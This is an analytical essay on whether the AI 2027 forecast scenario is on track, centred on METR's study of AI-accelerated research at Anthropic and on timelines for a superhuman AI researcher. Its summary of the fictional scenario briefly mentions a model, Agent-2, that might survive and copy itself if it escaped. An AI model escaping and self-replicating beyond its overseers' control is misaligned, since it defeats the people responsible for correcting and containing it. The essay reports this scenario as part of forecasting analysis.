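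The forecaster could reasonably publish "about 60%, and possibly as low as 35% if the company considers the ability dangerous". Finding out how many of the 50 tasks involve hacking and what the model costs to run would help her narrow that range more than reading another article about the score.

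## Was AI 2027 on track in late 2026?

Like the test T forecast, AI 2027 describes several cases in which a model becomes able to do something inside a company, here the fictional OpenBrain, and the public gets a version of it months later or never. On 4 December 2026, most of the story's important dates were still ahead. But a month earlier, METR had reported that AI research inside a real company, Anthropic, was speeding up much as the story describes for 2027.

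### The story from late 2026 to July 2027

AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that releases Agent-1-mini in late 2026 at a tenth of the cost of its flagship, Agent-1. In January 2027 OpenBrain is training Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, and OpenBrain keeps the model for its own research. China steals it in February. By March OpenBrain has Agent-3, a fast and cheap coder better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies at once.

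The public gets nothing from these advances until July, when rivals release models almost as good as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini. This model is weaker than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper, and it is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee.

| Date in the story | Event | Type | Status on 4 December 2026 |
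|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Agent-1-mini goes on sale at a tenth of the flagship's price | Public release | Partly met |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress | Internal ability | Not yet due |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 | Release decision | Partly met, early |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | Theft | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | Internal ability | Not yet due |
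| July 2027 | Agent-3-mini goes on sale | Public release | Not yet due |

No prediction had missed its deadline, because even "late 2026" had four weeks left. GPT-6.1 Sol is a close counterpart to Agent-1-mini at a fifth of Astra's price per token, though a strict judge would require a tenth.

It is harder to say whether companies are withholding models as OpenBrain does. Given recent release lags, Anthropic's three unreleased models may just have been awaiting a normal release. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes a clearer case of withholding. On 9 November Anthropic released two variants of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. OpenBrain is more secretive and gives customers no version of Agent-2.

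AI 2027 predicts that a fictional company, OpenBrain, will announce AGI in July 2027. In a sense, this part of the prediction came true ten months early, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". But the prediction also requires a model that can do the job of a typical employee at a leading AI company, and the slogan isn't evidence that GPT-6 Astra can do that.

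### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their study on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi, the blog of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces METR's summary of what it could see. The list includes:

- benchmark scores of unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount that AI agents spent on them;
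- records of how efficiently Anthropic had trained its models over the years, and of the computing power it used;
- staff numbers, volumes of code and spending on AI agents;
- internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done without close supervision;
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance.

Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring the speed-up also met METR frequently. The company refused a small number of data requests.

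In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of the study's opening. They did, and Anthropic's redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that could slow research, such as shortages of data or computing power. Readers therefore know that METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but not why. METR was not confident of this, because its view changed several times as it received more information.

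METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It had also criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. METR objected that the report used a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and that its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Six months later, METR reported such a speed-up.

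The project's main estimate was a doubled pace, though METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed with the main estimate.

### With and without the unreleased models

The clearest published evidence is the faster growth of scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR's figure of 1.9 has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings as much progress as 23 months used to. The result depends on which models are in the series and how the analyst treats Mythos, the unusually strong model from the spring of 2026:

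| Models and method | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Public models only, treating Mythos as a one-time jump | About 1, after the jump |
| Anthropic's estimate in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Same scores, allowing for Mythos's larger training run | 1.4 |

The last row comes from an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and reports on AI risk, calls it the strongest it has seen. His objection is that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a jump in ability that later models don't repeat. The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 amounts to about six months of progress at the old pace, so the jump would have to be about that large to explain it.

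The unreleased models came after Mythos, so they help test whether Mythos was only a one-time jump. If it was, later models should have improved at the old rate from a higher starting point. METR's reading is that they kept improving faster than that. This makes a pure jump less likely, but three more models from one company don't determine the new rate very precisely, and they also fit Ord's mixture of a jump and a smaller acceleration.

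METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version gave a result of around two. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left visible, not the main reason for its conclusion. He may be right, and METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but outsiders can't check this. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried a partial check with public data, expecting to cast doubt on the result, and says it convinced him.

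All the scores come from tasks that are easy to grade, and Infobae reports METR's warning that real improvement may be smaller than they suggest. The scores may also understate improvement. Mathematics benchmark scores are not rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to produce proofs for Millennium problems.

### From "twice as fast" to "five months ahead"

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress 1.72 times as fast, which is close to their figure.

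The team then compared 1.7 with the AI-driven speed-up in the scenario and concluded that reality was five months ahead. This surprised the team's own forecasters. In August, the most aggressive forecast from the team's model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at less than 4%.

A cruder comparison, using only the story's text, gives a smaller lead. The story describes how much AI speeds up the improvement of algorithms, and assumes that algorithms account for about half of all progress, with computing power providing the rest. AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. The latest Agent-1 doubles it, Agent-2 triples it in January 2027, and Agent-3 quadruples it in March. Tripling half of progress and leaving the other half alone makes the whole twice as fast. The same sum for the values in METR's range, always giving AI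 80% of the credit, produces these dates:

| Overall pace | Due to AI alone | Equivalent speed-up in algorithms | When the story reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.6 | Around mid-2026 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.4 | Around January 2027 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | March 2027 or slightly later |

METR's measurements ended in October 2026. This conversion puts the central estimate about three months ahead of the story rather than five, presumably because the team made different assumptions about how much computing power contributes. The width of the range is more important, since Anthropic is five months or more ahead of OpenBrain if the true pace is 3 but well over half a year behind if it is 1.3.

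The share of the credit given to AI, 80%, matters just as much. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This can be consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because Anthropic also spends on staff, data and experiments. If AI deserved 40% of the credit instead of 80%, the speed-up due to AI would be 1.36, a level AI 2027 reaches around the middle of 2026.

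### Productive staff and faster progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger productivity gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is different from the company's overall pace.

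A programmer who spends half her time coding, and codes 12 times as fast with AI, finishes her whole job only 1.85 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Even instant coding would only double her speed. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, made a related argument about Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code. If the rest of the work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could not raise the output of code that far. So either AI also speeds up the rest of the work, or staff now write code they would once have thought not worth the effort. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

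Overall AI progress also speeds up by less than staff productivity does, because researchers with twice as many ideas still have to test them on the same computers. Suppose, as an invented example, that making staff ten times as productive makes algorithmic research only 2.5 times as fast, and that algorithms provide half of all progress. Overall progress is then 1.75 times as fast. By the same rule, staff who are 1.7 times as productive would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. This is why Lifland and colleagues stress that 1.7-fold overall progress is a much bigger change than staff who get 1.7 times as much done. It is also why the 12-fold claim and the doubling don't contradict each other, though the polls are weak evidence for the doubling.

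### Fitting the forecast to November, then to May

The team's new forecasts are about a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches that point in September 2027 with a model called Agent-4.

The team's forecasting model simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about, for example, how quickly AI's "research taste" (its ability to choose promising experiments) improves. The team updated the forecast without changing the model's settings, by keeping only the futures that matched METR's figure, a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. In a typical one, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September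 2026.

The team then also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which moved the dates later. Many paths pass through 1.7 in November, some of them very steep, and the May estimate removes many of the steepest. If AI was adding 20% to the pace in May and 70% in November, its contribution grew 3.5-fold in six months. If it had been adding only 10% in May, its contribution would have grown sevenfold and would probably reach any later milestone sooner. Citing only "February 2027" therefore leaves out the later, less alarming result.

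Simpler methods gave a spread of dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in research taste as a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing benefit from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
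| Forecasting model, matched to November | February 2027 |
| Forecasting model, matched to November and May | Later than February 2027 |

These methods agree fairly well, but most use data from the same company, so they aren't six independent confirmations. The model had also given a probability of less than 4% to the value that the team then used to select its paths, which is a reason to doubt the model, including its predictions for after November. The team looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion. It published quickly and warned of possible mistakes, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the overall result.

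All the forecasters on the team expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of a date before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. In a second post, thezvi puts the chance for 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

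### Tasks of nine and sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that these forecasts rest on benchmarks that are weak evidence about real research. OpenAI and Google have both published how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. His OpenAI figure is already higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

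Naam calculates that estimates converting ECI scores into time horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's. AI 2027's original curve, which has now reached tasks of several months, is more than 100 times too long. A factor of 100 is a little under seven doublings, so at one doubling every four months, time horizons on real work would take more than two years to reach where AI 2027's curve is today. Naam also finds that the gap has been widening.

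Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert on it might need only a tenth of the time. Naam makes this point himself, and credits AI 2027 with acknowledging that benchmark times and real times could differ greatly. Removing that factor of ten from the gap still leaves a delay of about 13 months at the same doubling rate.

His data are weaker evidence against METR's finding. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them, and an assistant can save time without being reliable. At the 46% success rate that OpenAI's agents reached in October, handing over a three-hour task saves 1.4 hours on average, minus the time spent writing the instructions and checking the result. That is useful even though the task is far too long for the agents to complete 80% of the time. So research could be speeding up while AI reliably completes only short tasks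 by itself.

In AI 2027, research speeds up because AI has almost taken over the coding. At Anthropic, research appears to have reached a similar speed with people still directing it. If everything were five months ahead of the scenario, a superhuman coder would have existed since October 2026, but METR found no such coder. The five-month lead applies to only one measure, so it can't be subtracted from every date in the scenario.

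### One company, and evidence that nobody else can see

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepts that the redactions make METR's study harder to check. In the statement published by ETV Bharat, he argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. Naam calls it irresponsible to hide such evidence and points out that OpenAI has published far more about its own use of AI. Both can be right about the drawbacks. Either way, a forecaster has to rely more on METR's judgement than on its published data, and one careful team can be wrong.

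In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. If they or outsiders working inside another company measured the speed-up again, the result would be much better evidence than further commentary on the November study.

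The evidence comes from a single company, but this is a smaller problem for AI 2027 than for forecasts about the whole industry. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it, so acceleration at the leading company alone would fit the forecast. The acceleration is weaker evidence if Anthropic was catching up rather than pulling ahead. METR's lower estimate for all developers together suggests that some of it was catching up. But Claude Fable 5.2 set the ECI record in November, and a company that has only been catching up should slow down once it leads.

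Mowshowitz doesn't dispute the finding, but asks why it surprised anyone. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its document on Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's study, and later 1.7 in the one on Haiku 5.5. He therefore changed his own forecasts only slightly. The "less than 4%" came from Kokotajlo's August forecast, so it reflects almost three months of news, of which METR's report was only the last part. Still, a company's estimate of its own speed is weaker evidence than an outsider's, especially in the weeks before it sells shares to the public. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are unlikely to have found one because they were looking for it.

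Other researchers changed their forecasts more. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and says he was seriously wrong. Shlegeris now gives about a one-in-three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. Both were responding to the same study, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the study itself.

Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have stronger security and to monitor its AI development closely. In August it said that progress had sped up by "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated a factor of 1.97, just under 2, from Anthropic's private numbers. On 5 November, McCandlish promised a full analysis "in the coming weeks". 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since said in its latest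 stock market filing that it has crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and by what it expects from its next models. The filing supports METR's conclusion but doesn't independently confirm it, because both rely on Anthropic's data.

### A verdict for each part

Whether each part is on track depends on how its probability has changed since April 2025.

AI 2027's prediction of a cheaper public model is on track and nearly fulfilled. Companies routinely sell models close to their best at much lower prices. The only doubt is whether those prices are ten times lower, as predicted.

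AI 2027 is also on track in predicting that companies would withhold strong models. By late 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each restricted or cancelled a leading model for safety reasons. In the story, OpenBrain also has a selfish motive for withholding Agent-2, which it would rather use for research than sell. The real cases don't show how much that motive matters.

AI's contribution to research is probably ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR's central estimate supports this on either conversion, though its range includes values that would put Anthropic behind. No comparable public evidence exists about the theft of a leading model, which concerns security and espionage more than the pace of research.

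A superhuman coder by March 2027 looks doubtful. People were still directing most of the research at Anthropic in October, and OpenAI's agents were reliable only on short tasks. In August, Lifland put the probability of automated coding by June 2027 at 10%. METR's study is a reason to raise that figure, but four months is very little time for AI to go from assisting programmers to replacing them. A superhuman coder could still arrive later in 2027.

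The AI 2027 team now gives higher odds to the story's larger claim, that AI will surpass the best human experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027. Alexander's description of the story in April 2025 implied a chance of about one in five. The team now gives 35% to 65%, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Even with a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the event past 2027, the range would be about 25% to 46%. So by the team's own judgement, the scenario was on track in November 2026, nine months after they had measured it at 65% of its predicted pace. A reader who trusts Naam's data more than METR's could reasonably disagree.

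### The public release in July 2027

On 4 December, 239 days remained until the end of July 2027. In AI 2027, about four months pass between Agent-3 and the public release of Agent-3-mini, so a company with a typical lag would need the internal coder by the end of March. If the coder arrived in June instead, the company would have to release a public version within weeks, about as fast as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after first warning about its hacking ability.

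Faster internal research makes it more likely that the coder will exist in time, but it doesn't shorten the lag before public release and may lengthen it. In AI 2027, outside testers find that Agent-3-mini could help amateurs design a biological weapon, but OpenBrain can sell it because its safeguards hold up well against misuse. By contrast, weak misuse classifiers led to Anthropic's pause in November. If models improve faster than safeguards, an ability developed early could reach the public later than if it had been developed more slowly.

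Faster research also means that the same delay leaves the public further behind. If progress is twice as fast, a public model four months behind the internal one trails it in ability by as much as an eight-month delay would have meant before. The public can therefore get better models every few weeks and still fall further behind what companies use themselves. Even access to the same model would not fully close the gap. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, estimates that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times the computing power ordinary users have.

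Competition could still bring the release forward. In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini because its rivals have caught up with its January model, not because its research has reached some level. Any company could do the same in 2027, including one less cautious than Anthropic. A forecaster judging the July prediction should therefore give at least as much weight to what the second- and third-placed companies put on sale in the spring, and to whether Anthropic lifts its pause, as to the next estimate of Anthropic's internal pace.
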